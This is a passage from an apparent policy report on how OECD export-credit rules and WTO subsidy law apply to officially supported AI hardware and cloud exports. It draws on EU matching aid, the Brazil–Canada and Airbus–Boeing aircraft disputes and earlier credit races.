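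The second paragraph of item (k) is the safe haven. If a WTO member is a party to a qualifying international undertaking on official export credits, or applies its interest-rate provisions in practice, then an export credit that conforms to those provisions "shall not be considered an export subsidy prohibited by this Agreement". An undertaking qualifies if at least twelve of the WTO's original members were parties to it on 1 January 1979, or if it is a successor adopted by those members. The text doesn't name the undertaking, but the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* confirms that loans under the Arrangement benefit from the clause. China could therefore use the safe haven without joining the Arrangement, by lending on its interest terms.

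The WTO's exemption for loans that conform to the Arrangement may not protect a government that matches a rival's loan below the minimum rate. A lawyer could argue that it does, because Article 17 treats a matching loan as conforming, but then one government's breach of the rules would make the next government's loan legal. A WTO panel rejected a similar argument about an earlier version of the Arrangement, in a dispute over aircraft. Article 17 also gives reason for doubt, because it allows matching only "taking into account a Participant's international obligations", which include the SCM Agreement. A government that matches tied aid has an even weaker case, since Article 38 doesn't treat its terms as conforming.

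Under the SCM Agreement, a government can respond to a rival's prohibited subsidy by complaining to the WTO instead of matching it. If a panel upholds the complaint, it must recommend that the rival end the subsidy without delay. If the rival refuses, the WTO can authorise countermeasures. Article 32 limits action against another member's subsidy to what the WTO's rules on goods allow.

This remedy now works poorly. China brought a WTO case against the US Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidises clean energy. In January 2026 the panel found that the law's bonus tax credits for domestic content broke three WTO agreements, including the SCM Agreement (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). It also rejected the American justification for the credits (Zhou 2026, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*). The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. WTO members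 can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so China can't get authorisation to retaliate.

CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, calls the WTO's rules increasingly unenforceable against modern industrial policy. Article 3 of the SCM Agreement prohibits some subsidies, including the kind at issue in the American case, so CITP is too broad when it describes the agreement as disciplining subsidies rather than prohibiting them. But without a working appeals process, exporters have a reason to ask for a matching subsidy instead of a WTO complaint. Even a successful complaint would probably come too late for a company bidding on one data centre.

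### Which AI exports the rules cover

The Arrangement applies to exports of goods and services if the buyer has official support and at least two years to repay. It also covers financial leases, such as a three-year lease of AI servers with a government guarantee. A government can lend for 18 months at any rate without breaching the Arrangement, though the SCM Agreement would still apply if the loan were for hardware. Loans for AI chips can stay under the two-year threshold more easily than loans for power stations, because two years is a large part of a chip's working life.

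The repayment period also can't be longer than the useful life of what the exporter sells. The Arrangement has special annexes for climate projects, nuclear plants, aircraft and ships, but none for computing, so lenders have no agreed useful life for an AI chip. If the chips last five years, the limit would cut the subsidy on the ministry's ten-year loan from $12.8 million to $7.7 million.

A data centre is harder to judge, because its buildings and power equipment can outlast several generations of chips. The Arrangement allows lenders to use the useful life of the whole project "as appropriate". If they treated the data centre as a 15-year project, the subsidy would rise to $16.8 million. If they split the loan into $60 million over five years for the chips and $40 million over 15 years for the rest, the subsidy would be about $11.4 million.

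Matching also weakens the useful-life limit, because a participant may exceed it once a rival has. If China offered a ten-year loan for chips that last five years, Article 17 would let a participant offer the same term, and the loan would still count as conforming.

A monthly cloud subscription or pay-per-use access to an AI model usually involves no loan, so it falls outside the Arrangement. A government could bring either under the Arrangement by financing a multi-year contract in advance and giving the customer two years or more to repay. A discount alone is not an export credit, even if a government funds it.

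WTO law treats subsidies for goods and services differently. The SCM Agreement covers goods. Services come under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which took effect in January 1995 and binds all WTO members, according to the WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022). GATS does not ban export subsidies. In Article XV, members recognize that subsidies can distort trade in services and commit to negotiating rules on them, but the negotiations have produced none. A member that believes another's subsidy has harmed it can request consultations, and the other must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

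Under GATS, a country that has promised to treat foreign cloud companies as well as its own may have to offer them the same subsidies within its territory. That promise wouldn't stop it from paying its own companies to undercut foreign ones in another country, such as Egypt.

The table applies both sets of rules to officially supported AI exports. Its entries are interpretations of the texts, because no WTO panel has yet ruled on such exports.

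| Export | OECD Arrangement | WTO subsidy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, on a loan of two years or more | Covered; the hardware's useful life limits the loan | SCM Agreement |
| Complete data centre, on a loan of two years or more | Covered; the lender may use the project's useful life | SCM Agreement for the equipment, GATS for design and operation |
| Cloud subscription, paid monthly | Not covered | GATS |
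| AI model access, paid by use | Not covered | Unsettled, probably GATS |
| Cloud or model contract, on a loan of two years or more | Covered | Probably GATS |

Lawyers have not settled whether generative AI is a good or a service. If it is a service, the SCM Agreement would not cover most subsidies for AI models. Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, argues that the agreement regulates support only for physical products and so fails to deal with harmful AI subsidies. Chen writes about jobs rather than matching, and proposes tighter rules for subsidies that speed up the replacement of workers and more room for those that help workers adapt. By the same argument about scope, two governments that take turns subsidising cloud exports could not use the agreement against each other.

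But Chen's point concerns what the subsidised company sells, not the form of the help. The SCM Agreement covers subsidies for goods even when governments provide them as services. Its list of export subsidies includes services that a government supplies on better terms for making exported goods than for making goods sold at home. Cheap computing time for a robot maker's exported robots could meet that description, but the same help for a company that sells access to a chatbot probably couldn't.

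A seller of both hardware and services can exploit the gap. It could sell servers at full price, financed by a loan that follows the Arrangement, and add three years of cloud service at a price its government subsidises. A rival could argue that the cheap service is really a subsidy for the servers, but it would have to prove the connection. A government trying to match the package would have no agreed method for valuing the cloud service and would not have to notify anyone of it.

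### The European Union's matching aid

An EU member state usually needs the European Commission's approval to subsidise particular companies. One aim of these state-aid rules is to prevent subsidy races between member states. In March 2023 the Commission relaxed the rules for clean technology to counter the effects of the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts new Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework*. The European Commission's *State aid* (2023) announced "matching aid", an option for exceptional cases where a company might otherwise invest outside Europe.

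The name is slightly misleading, because the rule can require a government to pay less than its rival. The largest permitted aid, A, is

A = min(S, G),

where S is the subsidy the company could get for an equivalent investment abroad, and G is the funding gap, the smallest amount that would persuade it to choose Europe. The gap is the project's value to the company abroad, including the foreign subsidy, minus its value in Europe before aid.

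Suppose a battery plant would be worth €200 million to its owner in Europe. In the United States it would be worth €100 million without support and €600 million with a €500 million subsidy. A European government could pay only the €400 million difference, known as the funding gap. It wouldn't need to match the full American subsidy, because the plant is worth more in Europe before support. If the American plant were worth €300 million before support, the gap would be €600 million, but the European government could pay only €500 million because the rule doesn't let it exceed the foreign subsidy. The company would then build in America.

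The 2023 rules covered batteries, solar panels, wind turbines, heat pumps, electrolysers and carbon capture, along with their key components and raw materials. A plant had to be in an economically weaker region that qualified for regional aid, or be part of a project spanning at least three member states. It also had to use the cleanest available production technology, and the aid could not cause a company to move investment from one member state to another.

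### Northvolt's plant at Heide

Germany was the first country to use matching aid. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, was considering the United States for a new plant because the Inflation Reduction Act offered more generous subsidies. It agreed to build at Heide, in northern Germany, after the German government pledged in May 2023 to match the American offer, according to Power Technology. A German budget freeze in November put the money in doubt until the government granted an exception, Sifted reported.

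The Commission approved the €902 million aid package on 8 January 2024. It consisted of a €700 million grant and a €202 million guarantee. About €564 million of the grant was to come from the federal government and €136 million from Schleswig-Holstein, according to Battery-News' *EU Approves German Aid for Northvolt*. Northvolt planned to create about 3,000 jobs, start production in 2026 and eventually make enough batteries for 600,000 electric cars a year.

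Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, put the investment in the plant at about €2.5 billion in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager*, while Sifted reported an estimate of €4.5 billion for the whole facility. The package was worth 36% of the first figure and 20% of the second, counting the guarantee at the full €202 million.

Vestager cited internal Northvolt documents as evidence of the American alternative, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission approves an initial German “matching aid” of €902 million*. The Commission found the aid proportionate and within the limit set by the American subsidy, according to its press release, reprinted by chemicalparks.eu as *Commission approves €902 million German State aid measure to support Northvolt*. Internal documents are better evidence than an exporter's word that a rival has made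 an offer, and the American tax credits were public law. But the choice between two sites existed mainly in the company's own plans, and a company that knows Europe will match has a reason to prepare a serious American plan even if it would rather build in Europe.

Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025, fourteen months after the approval. In August Lyten, an American battery company, agreed to buy most of its remaining assets, including the Heide project. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that Europe could compete in the main types of car battery, where China, South Korea and Japan have an advantage. The matching test couldn't have settled this, because the United States' willingness to subsidise a plant doesn't show that the plant will make money. The funding-gap calculation does include expected profits, but it relies on the company's forecasts.

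The approval also doesn't show how much Germany spent. It allowed the government to provide up to €902 million, but a company that never completes a plant may never collect the full amount. The matching rule therefore raised the subsidy on offer in Europe, but its public cost and benefit are much less certain. The rule also couldn't have deterred the American subsidy, which Congress enacted before matching aid existed.

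### The 2025 renewal and AI

The European Commission kept matching aid when it replaced the 2023 rules with the *Framework for State Aid measures to support the Clean Industrial Deal* (2025), which took effect on 25 June 2025 and runs until the end of 2030. The framework retains the lower-of-two limit and details the evidence required. The company must show what subsidy it could credibly receive outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and that it wouldn't build inside the area without aid. It must also supply a spreadsheet comparing the two projects' costs, revenues and final values.

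Supporting documents, such as board papers, risk assessments and business plans, must date from the time of the company's decision. This makes it harder to invent a foreign alternative afterwards, though a company that plans ahead can still prepare the necessary documents in time. The Commission compares the present values of the two subsidies, such as a European grant paid now and an American tax credit spread over many years. In volatile markets, it requires the company to return part of any profit above the forecast.

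The limits on matching aid are much looser than those on ordinary subsidies for clean-technology factories. In most places, an ordinary scheme can pay a large company at most 15% of a project's investment costs, up to €150 million. In the poorest regions, the limits are 35% and €350 million. Matching aid has no fixed ceiling, though the Commission is unlikely to approve more than the plant's capital cost. Northvolt's €700 million grant was twice the highest ordinary ceiling. A credible foreign offer can therefore be worth hundreds of millions of euros to a company.

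The 2025 framework also lets governments match subsidies in more places. A plant no longer has to be in an assisted region or part of a project across several countries if the member state shows that an assisted region would be less efficient. But the state should also show that the plant will fill a gap in European supply without displacing existing or planned capacity.

European law lets member states match subsidies from outside the European Economic Area but gives them no similar permission to match each other. When a company's alternative site is inside the Area, the funding-gap calculation must ignore any subsidy on offer there. If France offers €300 million for a plant, Germany can't use that offer to justify paying more. The Commission also has serious objections to aid that draws a plant away from a poorer European region or moves jobs from one European site to another. It can enforce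 these limits because it reviews the aid in advance.

Matching aid doesn't cover AI computing. The 2025 framework allows it only for factories that make the products listed in an annex, their main components or the critical raw materials they need. The annex lists clean-energy and other low-carbon technologies, but no AI chips, servers or data centres. A factory making batteries or power transformers could qualify even if it sold them to data centres, because both are listed. A member state that wanted to match a foreign subsidy for a chip factory or a data centre would need approval under other state-aid rules.

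## Aircraft: a matching defence tested at the World Trade Organization

Canada defended matching before a WTO panel in 2001. Its government had agreed to finance an American airline's purchase of Canadian jets on terms meant to equal a Brazilian offer, and Brazil complained that the loan was an illegal export subsidy. Canada lost, although the European Union and the United States supported its reading of the rules. The ruling came more than five years into a dispute over small passenger jets, which Embraer makes in Brazil and Bombardier then made in Canada.

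### PROEX and the first two complaints

In 1991 Brazil set up PROEX, a programme to support export finance. When a bank lent to a foreign buyer of Embraer jets, the Brazilian treasury paid the bank part of the interest so that it could charge the buyer less. According to the WTO's *Brazil* (1999), the first panel report on the programme, these payments could reach 3.8 percentage points a year and did not vary with the bank's own cost of borrowing. PROEX usually supported loans of up to ten years, but officials often allowed 15 for regional jets. If an airline repaid a 15-year loan in 30 equal instalments of principal, payments of 3.8 points would have a present value of about 21% of the loan at a 7% discount rate.

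Canada complained to the WTO in June 1996. It soon asked for a panel, withdrew the request so that the two sides could negotiate, and asked again in July 1998. By then Brazil had filed its own complaint, about Canada's support for Bombardier. Panels reported on both cases on 14 April 1999 and found against both governments. Canada's prohibited subsidies included loans from the Canada Account, a government fund for deals that a minister considers in the national interest. After appeals, each country had until 18 November 1999 to withdraw its subsidies.

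For new contracts, Brazil cut the payments to 2.5 points, worth about 14% of the same loan, but it kept paying the old rate on jets it had already promised to support. WTO panellists and appeal judges ruled in 2000 that it had still not complied. Canada's trade minister promised to approve only Canada Account loans that complied with the OECD Arrangement. Brazil objected that this promise meant little because the Arrangement allowed so many departures from its own rules, one of which was matching.

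### How the 2000 panel read "conformity"

The WTO's safe haven protects export credits that conform to the Arrangement's interest-rate provisions. Canada thought this included matching loans, since the Arrangement allows them. The panel in the WTO's *Canada* (2000) disagreed. It first found that the safe haven could cover direct loans, refinancing and interest subsidies at fixed rates for two years or more, but not guarantees, insurance or floating-rate loans, because the Arrangement set minimum interest rates only for fixed-rate support (paragraph 5.106).

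A qualifying loan also had to meet the Arrangement's other limits, such as the minimum down payment and the maximum repayment period (paragraph 5.114). The panel reasoned that a minimum interest rate would restrain nobody if a buyer could take 100 years to repay.

The panel distinguished between matching exceptions, which the Arrangement permits within limits, and matching derogations, which are terms that break its rules (paragraphs 5.121 to 5.126). Suppose the minimum rate is 5%. If a rival lends at 5% but extends the repayment period as far as a permitted exception allows, a government can match the longer period and keep the protection of the safe haven. If the rival lends at 4%, it breaks the rules, and so does a government that matches that rate. The Arrangement tolerated such matching, but the panel still treated it as breaking the rules because the participants themselves had described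 such terms as "non-conforming".

The panel also worried about the consequences of Canada's reading:

- Export credits would have no real limits if a government could lawfully match any illegal offer, however generous (paragraph 5.137).
- Governments outside the Arrangement would be at a disadvantage, because participants tell only each other what they have offered (paragraph 5.134).
- Rich countries could cancel the extra freedom to subsidise that WTO rules give developing countries, simply by matching their offers (paragraph 5.136).
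- A WTO member could escape its obligations by pointing to the behaviour of a country that had never joined (paragraph 5.138). China was such a country in 2000.

The minister's promise did not rule out matching illegal offers, so the panel found it insufficient. Canada did not appeal this part of the ruling, and WTO members adopted it in August 2000.

### The loan to Air Wisconsin

In late October 2000 Canadian officials learned that Air Wisconsin, an American regional airline, could get cheap finance if it bought Embraer jets. On 10 January 2001 Canada's industry minister, Brian Tobin, announced a Canada Account loan for the airline to buy Bombardier jets instead. According to the WTO's *Canada* (2002), he said the loan offered "a better rate than one would normally get on a commercial lending basis". Air Wisconsin ordered 51 jets, placed conditional orders for 24 more and took options on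 another 75. Bombardier valued the firm and conditional orders at about $1.68 billion.

Canada required Air Wisconsin to confirm in writing that the Canadian offer, taken as a whole, was no better than the Brazilian one. This confirmation is weak evidence that the two offers matched exactly, because the airline had to sign it to get the loan.

It is also unclear whether the Brazilian government had made an offer for Canada to match. During the case Canada added a second defence, arguing that Embraer's offer was an ordinary commercial one and that a loan on equal terms therefore contained no subsidy. The 2002 WTO panel rejected this defence. It accepted that the Brazilian government had not officially supported the offer (paragraph 7.149), but found that Embraer had made it expecting support, which it had often received before (paragraph 7.148). Canada had also told the other participants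 in the Arrangement that Embraer's rate was well below what such an airline would pay in the market. Canada therefore matched a company's offer that probably relied on future state support, so its loan falls somewhere between matching a documented subsidy and acting on an expected one.

Brazil made a similar claim about its own subsidies. In 2001 it told another WTO panel that PROEX was meant to keep Embraer from being at a disadvantage against manufacturers whose sales had official support. If both governments say they are only responding, an outsider can't tell from their claims who moved first.

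### Does matching enforce the rules or undermine them?

Canada's main legal argument in 2001 was that only the first offer breaks the Arrangement, because one article forbids that offer while another expressly permits matching it. Canada also argued that because WTO remedies apply only to the future, a country that subsidises illegally can keep the sales it has already won, and rivals that could not match the subsidy would always be behind. Brazil replied that matching was not part of the interest-rate provisions, and that Canada had failed to verify the first offer, notify the other participants properly or match the terms exactly.

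The European Union and the United States joined the case as third parties, and both said that matching deters subsidies. In the WTO's *Third-Party Submissions*, the EU argued that a government that expects others to match loses its main reason to break the rules (paragraph 66 of its submission). The United States called matching the Arrangement's "key enforcement provision" and said the prospect of a subsidy "race to the bottom" discourages the first illegal offer (paragraphs 12 and 13). In the server model, a firm promise to match keeps both subsidies at zero for the same reason. Neither government gave an example of a subsidy that the threat of matching had prevented.

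The 2002 WTO panel agreed with the earlier ruling and answered the new arguments. It reasoned that if a matched derogation counted as conforming, a government could comply with the interest-rate provisions without respecting the minimum rate (paragraph 7.165). The lawful rate would then be whatever a rival had offered, leaving no objective standard (paragraph 7.177). The panel also said that if remedies apply only to the future, that is what WTO members chose when they wrote the rules, and the same rules require them to bring disputes to the WTO instead of acting on their own (paragraph 7.170). It concluded that, as a matter of law, matching a derogation could never qualify for the safe haven (paragraph 7.180), so it didn't have to decide whether Canada had followed the matching procedure.

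The panel did not deny that matching can deter, and quoted an earlier panel's view that matching "may serve an important deterrent and enforcement function" in an informal agreement such as the Arrangement. But the SCM Agreement is binding, and the panel thought that members could enforce it through the WTO's courts (paragraph 7.176). The strength of this argument depends largely on how well those courts work. Canada waited four and a half years after its first complaint for authorisation to retaliate, long enough for Embraer to sell hundreds of jets. The argument is weaker still now that the WTO has no working appeals process.

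The dispute is a poor test of whether matching deters subsidies. PROEX supported Embraer's sales during the 1990s, when the Arrangement already allowed Canada to match, so the possibility of a match evidently did not stop Brazil. But a supporter of matching could answer that Canada had not firmly promised to match. The 2000 ruling had also weakened any threat to match about five months before Canadian officials heard of the offer to Air Wisconsin.

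### What each side could do in return

WTO arbitrators gave each country permission to retaliate against the other, mainly through higher tariffs.

| | Canada against Brazil | Brazil against Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | August 2000 | February 2003 |
| Amount requested | C$700 million a year | US$3.36 billion |
| Amount allowed | C$344.2 million a year | US$247.8 million in total |
| Basis | Estimated subsidy on 1,118 jets over six years | Estimated subsidy on 63 jets, plus 20% |
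| Ever used | No | No |

In the first arbitration, Brazil wanted to count only the sales that Canada might have won without PROEX, which it estimated at about eight jets a year. According to the WTO's *Brazil* (2000), the arbitrators instead counted the whole subsidy, including the part for models that Bombardier didn't compete with. They reasoned that retaliation is supposed to make a country withdraw a prohibited subsidy, regardless of whom it harmed. They estimated the subsidy at US$1.40 billion for 2000 to 2005, divided it by six and converted the result into Canadian dollars.

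The second calculation began with the price of one jet, US$22.4 million. The arbitrators in the WTO's *Canada* (2003) compared the payments on Canada's loan with those on an estimated commercial loan and put the present value of the difference at $3,277,735 per jet, or about 15% of the price. They multiplied this by the 63 jets Bombardier had not delivered by the compliance deadline of 20 May 2002, assuming the airline would confirm all its conditional orders. The result was $206.5 million.

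Canada asked the arbitrators to halve this amount, arguing that it had only been responding to Brazil and had believed in good faith that matching was legal. The arbitrators refused any reduction. They wrote that an export subsidy remains prohibited even when it is a response to another, and that Canada should not have taken the law into its own hands "even if Brazil was at the origin of the subsidy competition" (paragraphs 97 to 100 of the decision's third part). They doubted Canada's good faith because it had known about the 2000 ruling, and added that good faith would not have justified a reduction anyway, since most governments that lose a case believed they were complying.

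The arbitrators then added 20%, or $41.3 million, because Canada had said it would honour its contract with Air Wisconsin and not withdraw the loan. The matching was not a reason for the increase. The arbitrators admitted that they had no formula for it and that others might see it as symbolic.

Canada's complaint about remedies proved partly right, and Canada itself benefited. Bombardier had delivered 12 of the jets before the deadline, and the arbitrators left them out of their calculation. At the same value per jet, Canada faced no penalty for about $39 million of subsidy. Brazil had tried to overcome this weakness by basing its request on the competitive harm to Embraer, which gave a figure about 16 times the subsidy the arbitrators counted. The arbitrators found that Brazil had not supported this estimate well enough, though they agreed that a small difference in interest rates can decide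 a whole contract. A government that cares about winning the sale may therefore accept the risk of retaliation worth only a little more than the subsidy.

WTO members authorised Canada's retaliation in December 2000 and Brazil's in March 2003, but neither government retaliated. Tariffs would have raised prices for their own importers, and after 2003 each government could have answered the other's tariffs with its own. The arbitrators in the second case had urged the two sides to settle.

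Canada could perhaps have matched Brazil's subsidy lawfully if it had first asked the WTO for permission. In the 2000 arbitration, Brazil accepted that Canada could have requested permission to pay a counter-subsidy, and Canada said it had considered this but decided against it. The arbitrators warned that a counter-subsidy might hurt other countries that make the same product. The 2003 arbitrators objected to Canada using one without first going to the WTO. Neither group ruled on whether the WTO could approve a counter-subsidy.

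### The Arrangement's answer to the panels

The panels interpreted an earlier version of the Arrangement, which lacked the sentence in today's Article 17 that treats a matching loan as conforming. That sentence appears to date from the general rewrite the participants completed in late 2003, after the EU, the United States and Canada had lost the argument at the WTO.

The new sentence removes one of the panels' reasons, that the participants themselves regarded matched derogations as non-conforming. It also has some legal weight, because the 2000 WTO panel recognised that the participants can change the scope of the safe haven by changing the Arrangement (paragraph 5.132). But in the same paragraph the panel warned against any reading that lets the participants give themselves better treatment than other WTO members get. The sentence does not address the panels' other objections, so a government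 that matched below the minimum rate would still take a considerable legal risk.

A participant would run the same risk if it matched a cheap Chinese loan for AI servers. China could bring a complaint even if the Chinese loan had come first, as Brazil's case shows. The participant could also complain about the Chinese loan, but that would not make its own loan legal.

### The 2007 aircraft agreement

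In July 2007 Brazil joined Canada, the EU, the United States and several other governments in the Aircraft Sector Understanding, an agreement on export credits for civil aircraft. It is part of the OECD Arrangement, but Brazil took part as an equal without joining the rest of the Arrangement. Like the Arrangement's general rules, it set limits on interest rates, risk premiums and repayment periods. It also required participants to tell each other about their offers, which gave Brazil the information that outsiders had lacked. A 2011 revision put large and regional aircraft under one set of terms and normally limited loans to 12 years.

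Litigation had already moved Brazil towards these terms. After its second defeat, Brazil changed PROEX again so that payments could not take a buyer's interest rate below the Arrangement's minimum. In 2001 the WTO panel found that the programme's rules no longer required Brazil to give an illegal subsidy, although it expected that most payments would still benefit the buyer (paragraphs 5.50 and 5.51). The floor on interest rates is the clearest case of restraint in the dispute, and it resulted from rulings rather than from matching.

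The rulings also gave both countries reasons to want a common agreement, which offered them clearer legal protection. Each had lost cases and faced possible retaliation. Canada had learned that it could not rely on matching to defend a cheap loan. Brazil had accepted the Arrangement's minimum rate without having a say in setting it.

But litigation does not easily explain why the agreement took four more years or why it also covered Airbus and Boeing. The old rules treated aircraft with more than 70 seats separately. In 2004 Embraer began delivering a new family of jets with about 70 to more than 100 seats. These competed with the smallest Airbus and Boeing models, so European and American officials now had their own reasons to want Brazil covered by the rules.

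Litigation was probably the main reason Brazil and Canada were ready to agree, and the market was probably the main reason the agreement became so broad. Matching contributed mostly by provoking the Air Wisconsin case. These judgements are based on the order of events and each side's apparent interests, which do not prove causation.

Aircraft are also unusually well suited to such an agreement. Few companies make them, airlines have credit ratings, and lenders know roughly what a used jet will sell for. Governments would find it harder to agree on standard terms for an AI data centre, because its chips are short-lived and its services are bundled.

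### Airbus and Boeing

The dispute between Airbus and Boeing, the two largest aircraft makers, lasted longer and was more about the cost of developing aircraft than about loans to airlines. France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom lent Airbus money to develop new models. Airbus repaid it mainly out of later sales, so the governments shared the loss if a model sold badly. European officials said this "launch aid" offset the support Boeing received through military and space research contracts and state tax breaks. American officials said launch aid had shifted Airbus's risks to taxpayers and so let it take sales from Boeing. They mostly denied that the research contracts were subsidies, so they did not defend them as a way to match Airbus's aid.

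In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit both kinds of support. Launch aid could cover no more than 33% of a new aircraft's development cost, and the benefit from government research could not exceed 3% of the civil aircraft industry's yearly sales. The agreement shows that governments can cap different forms of subsidy without making them identical. But the two sides disagreed about how to value the research, and in October 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a complaint with the WTO. The EU filed its own complaint the same day.

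Each side eventually won a large part of its case. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against up to about $7.5 billion of European trade a year. A year later they allowed the EU to retaliate against up to $3.99 billion of American trade a year (Raja 2020, *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation in Boeing dispute, says WTO*). Unlike Brazil and Canada, both sides used their authorisations, putting tariffs on each other's aircraft and on unrelated goods such as wine, cheese and spirits.

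Some of the subsidies then shrank. In 2020 Washington State ended a tax break for Boeing, and Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain higher interest on loans for its A350. Each side said it now complied, and the other disagreed. The timing suggests that tariffs, or the threat of them, did more to reduce these subsidies than decades of each side subsidizing its own company in response to the other. But this took about 16 years from the first complaints, and by then both companies had developed and sold the aircraft in question.

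In June 2021 the EU and the United States agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years, and the United Kingdom reached a similar agreement with the United States. The EU and the United States said they intended to finance their aircraft makers on market terms and to keep research funding open and transparent. They also agreed to work together against unfair support by other countries, above all China, whose state-owned company COMAC was developing a competitor to their best-selling jets. In the server model, a third exporter that stays outside an agreement gives the other two countries less reason to hold back on subsidies. In the aircraft dispute, a common competitor seems to have helped bring the two rivals together. An agreement on AI exports between the United States and China would lack that incentive, because they are each other's main competitor.

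The truce suspended the tariffs for five years, until July 2026. It did not cancel either side's WTO authorisation or settle which past subsidies were legal, so keeping the tariffs off after that date depended on a further decision by each government.

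## Case histories: export credit, farm exports and US state tax incentives

Lawsuits and tariffs had much of the influence on how the aircraft disputes turned out. Courts played little part in three other subsidy contests that ran for years, so the effects of matching are easier to see. In the 1970s, rich countries competed to offer foreign buyers cheap loans, then agreed on limits. The United States and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, subsidised wheat against each other from 1985 until world trade talks capped the practice. Since the 1930s, American states have offered companies money and tax breaks to move.

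### The credit race of the 1970s

It is unclear who started the export credit race. In the late 1960s the United States lent to foreign buyers for long periods at close to market rates. European agencies found it harder to raise long-term money, so they lent for shorter periods at subsidised rates. Each side could regard the other as the first mover, and neither would give up its own method, according to Levit (2004) in *The Dynamics of International Trade Finance Regulation*.

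After oil prices jumped in 1973, importing countries needed more exports to pay for fuel, and interest rates climbed. A government that kept its lending rate unchanged now gave a bigger subsidy without having decided to. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between market interest rates and the rates that official lenders charged. The estimates are from Moravcsik's *Disciplining Trade Finance* (1989), as reproduced by Levit.

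| | 1972 | 1973 | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| France | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| West Germany | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Japan | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | −1 |
| United States | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The gap widened everywhere in 1973 but stayed wide only in Britain. Official long-term lending grew more steadily, rising almost fivefold between 1972 and 1982, although American consumer prices also more than doubled in that time.

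Finance ministers first discussed limits on export credit on the fringes of a World Bank and International Monetary Fund meeting in 1973. Several governments issued parallel declarations in 1976, and a larger group adopted the Arrangement in 1978, with minimum interest rates of 7.5% to 8%. These minimums were fixed, but long-term American rates had reached 14% by 1980. A ten-year loan at 8% when the market rate is 14% carries a subsidy of about 20% of its face value, well above the 12.8% in the ministry's data-centre loan. So for several years the rules allowed large subsidies, while stopping low-interest countries such as Japan from lending at their own market rates.

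The participants raised the minimum interest rate to between 10% and 12% in 1983. They then replaced it in stages with rates linked to each currency's government bonds, completing the change with an agreement in 1994. Removing most of the interest subsidy took 16 years.

Levit doubts that the agreement came about only because subsidies had become too expensive. The cost per loan barely changed for the United States in 1973, and by 1977 it had fallen back to 1972 levels or lower in France, West Germany and Japan, yet cooperation deepened in 1976 and 1978. She gives more credit to the rules, which were precise and which the participants adopted by consensus, one step at a time. She scored lenders' published programmes for compliance on a four-point scale, and the participants averaged 3.4 in 2003. Some governments outside the Arrangement averaged 3.0, so its terms had become customary beyond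 its membership. These findings call for some caution because Levit had worked as a lawyer at EXIM, and because a published programme can follow the rules more closely than the loans made under it.

Moravcsik puts more weight on power, along with how each government was organised and the value of shared information. In 1979 the US Treasury set out a strategy of using long-term credits as a threat. The threat was well chosen because European lenders would have struggled to match long loans. The Treasury also faced a divided European Community. France, Italy and Belgium opposed tighter limits, while West Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and usually Britain favoured them.

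### Aid as a substitute for cheap interest

When the Arrangement made it harder to subsidize interest rates, governments turned to aid. A donor would combine a grant with an ordinary export loan, on condition that the buyer spent both on the donor's goods. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, observed that changes to the Arrangement had reduced interest-rate subsidies but made these "mixed credits" more generous.

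The participants responded by raising the minimum share of each aid package that had to be a gift from 20% to 25% in 1985, and to 35% under an agreement reached in 1987, according to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024). On a $100 million project, a government that wanted to tie its aid had to give away $35 million instead of $20 million, so it could afford fewer such offers.

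The 1987 agreement also changed how governments measured the gift in a loan. Until then they had discounted repayments at 10%, whatever the currency. Suppose Japan's market interest rate was 5%. A 20-year loan at that rate, repaid in equal yearly instalments of principal, contains no subsidy. Discounted at 10%, it appears to contain a gift worth 29% of the loan, enough to pass the 1985 test. The new discount rates varied by currency and removed most of this error.

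France was the main target of American complaints, but the United States had helped create the problem. A Treasury official told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the United States had cut its own aid for large construction projects in favour of basic human needs, and then found its exporters competing against countries that still paid for power stations and telephone networks (*Export Promotion*, 2002). Other donors could fairly say that they were continuing to give aid in the usual way.

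### The American war chest

Congress created a programme to match tied aid in 1983 and gave it a dedicated fund, known as the War Chest, in 1986. The report accompanying the 1986 law gave the fund's "overriding purpose" as strengthening the Treasury Secretary's position in negotiations to limit tied aid. The Treasury therefore controlled the money, although EXIM held it and dealt with the exporters.

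The Reagan administration asked for $300 million for the fund, partly to put pressure on France and partly to head off a $1 billion version in Congress, according to a personal communication that Moravcsik cites. A few months earlier, EXIM's head had testified against such a fund.

The 1987 agreement came soon afterwards, which fits the view that the threat worked. France's position also fits that view. It announced cuts to export credit subsidies in September 1985 but still strongly supported tied aid, so a change in its own views does not easily explain why it accepted tighter rules. The evidence is still circumstantial. Budget deficits were growing in France and Britain, and Germany and others within the Community had wanted limits all along, which may also help explain the agreement.

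The first results were poor. GAO's *Export Credits* reports that by December 1988 most new offers contained a gift of about 35%, as the agreement required, but the number of offers had risen. Some of the increase may have come from governments reporting their offers more fully.

The participants went further in December 1991 with the Helsinki Package, which took effect in February 1992. It introduced limits on tied aid to richer developing countries and for commercially viable projects, which are still in force. Offers of tied aid then fell from about $9.3 billion in 1991 to $3.5 billion in 1998, $3.4 billion in 2001 and about $2.1 billion in 2002.

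Restraint explains only part of that fall, because the figures also depend on how donors label their aid. Japan's tied aid rose to $1.9 billion in 2001 after the country reclassified some programmes from "untied" to "tied", and relabelling in the other direction can lower the figure. The Treasury also suspected other donors of giving untied aid that in practice went to their own firms. GAO's *International Trade* criticised the Helsinki rules for their escape clauses and lack of enforcement. In 1995 GAO thought that American efforts seemed to have reduced tied aid but that it was too early to measure their effect.

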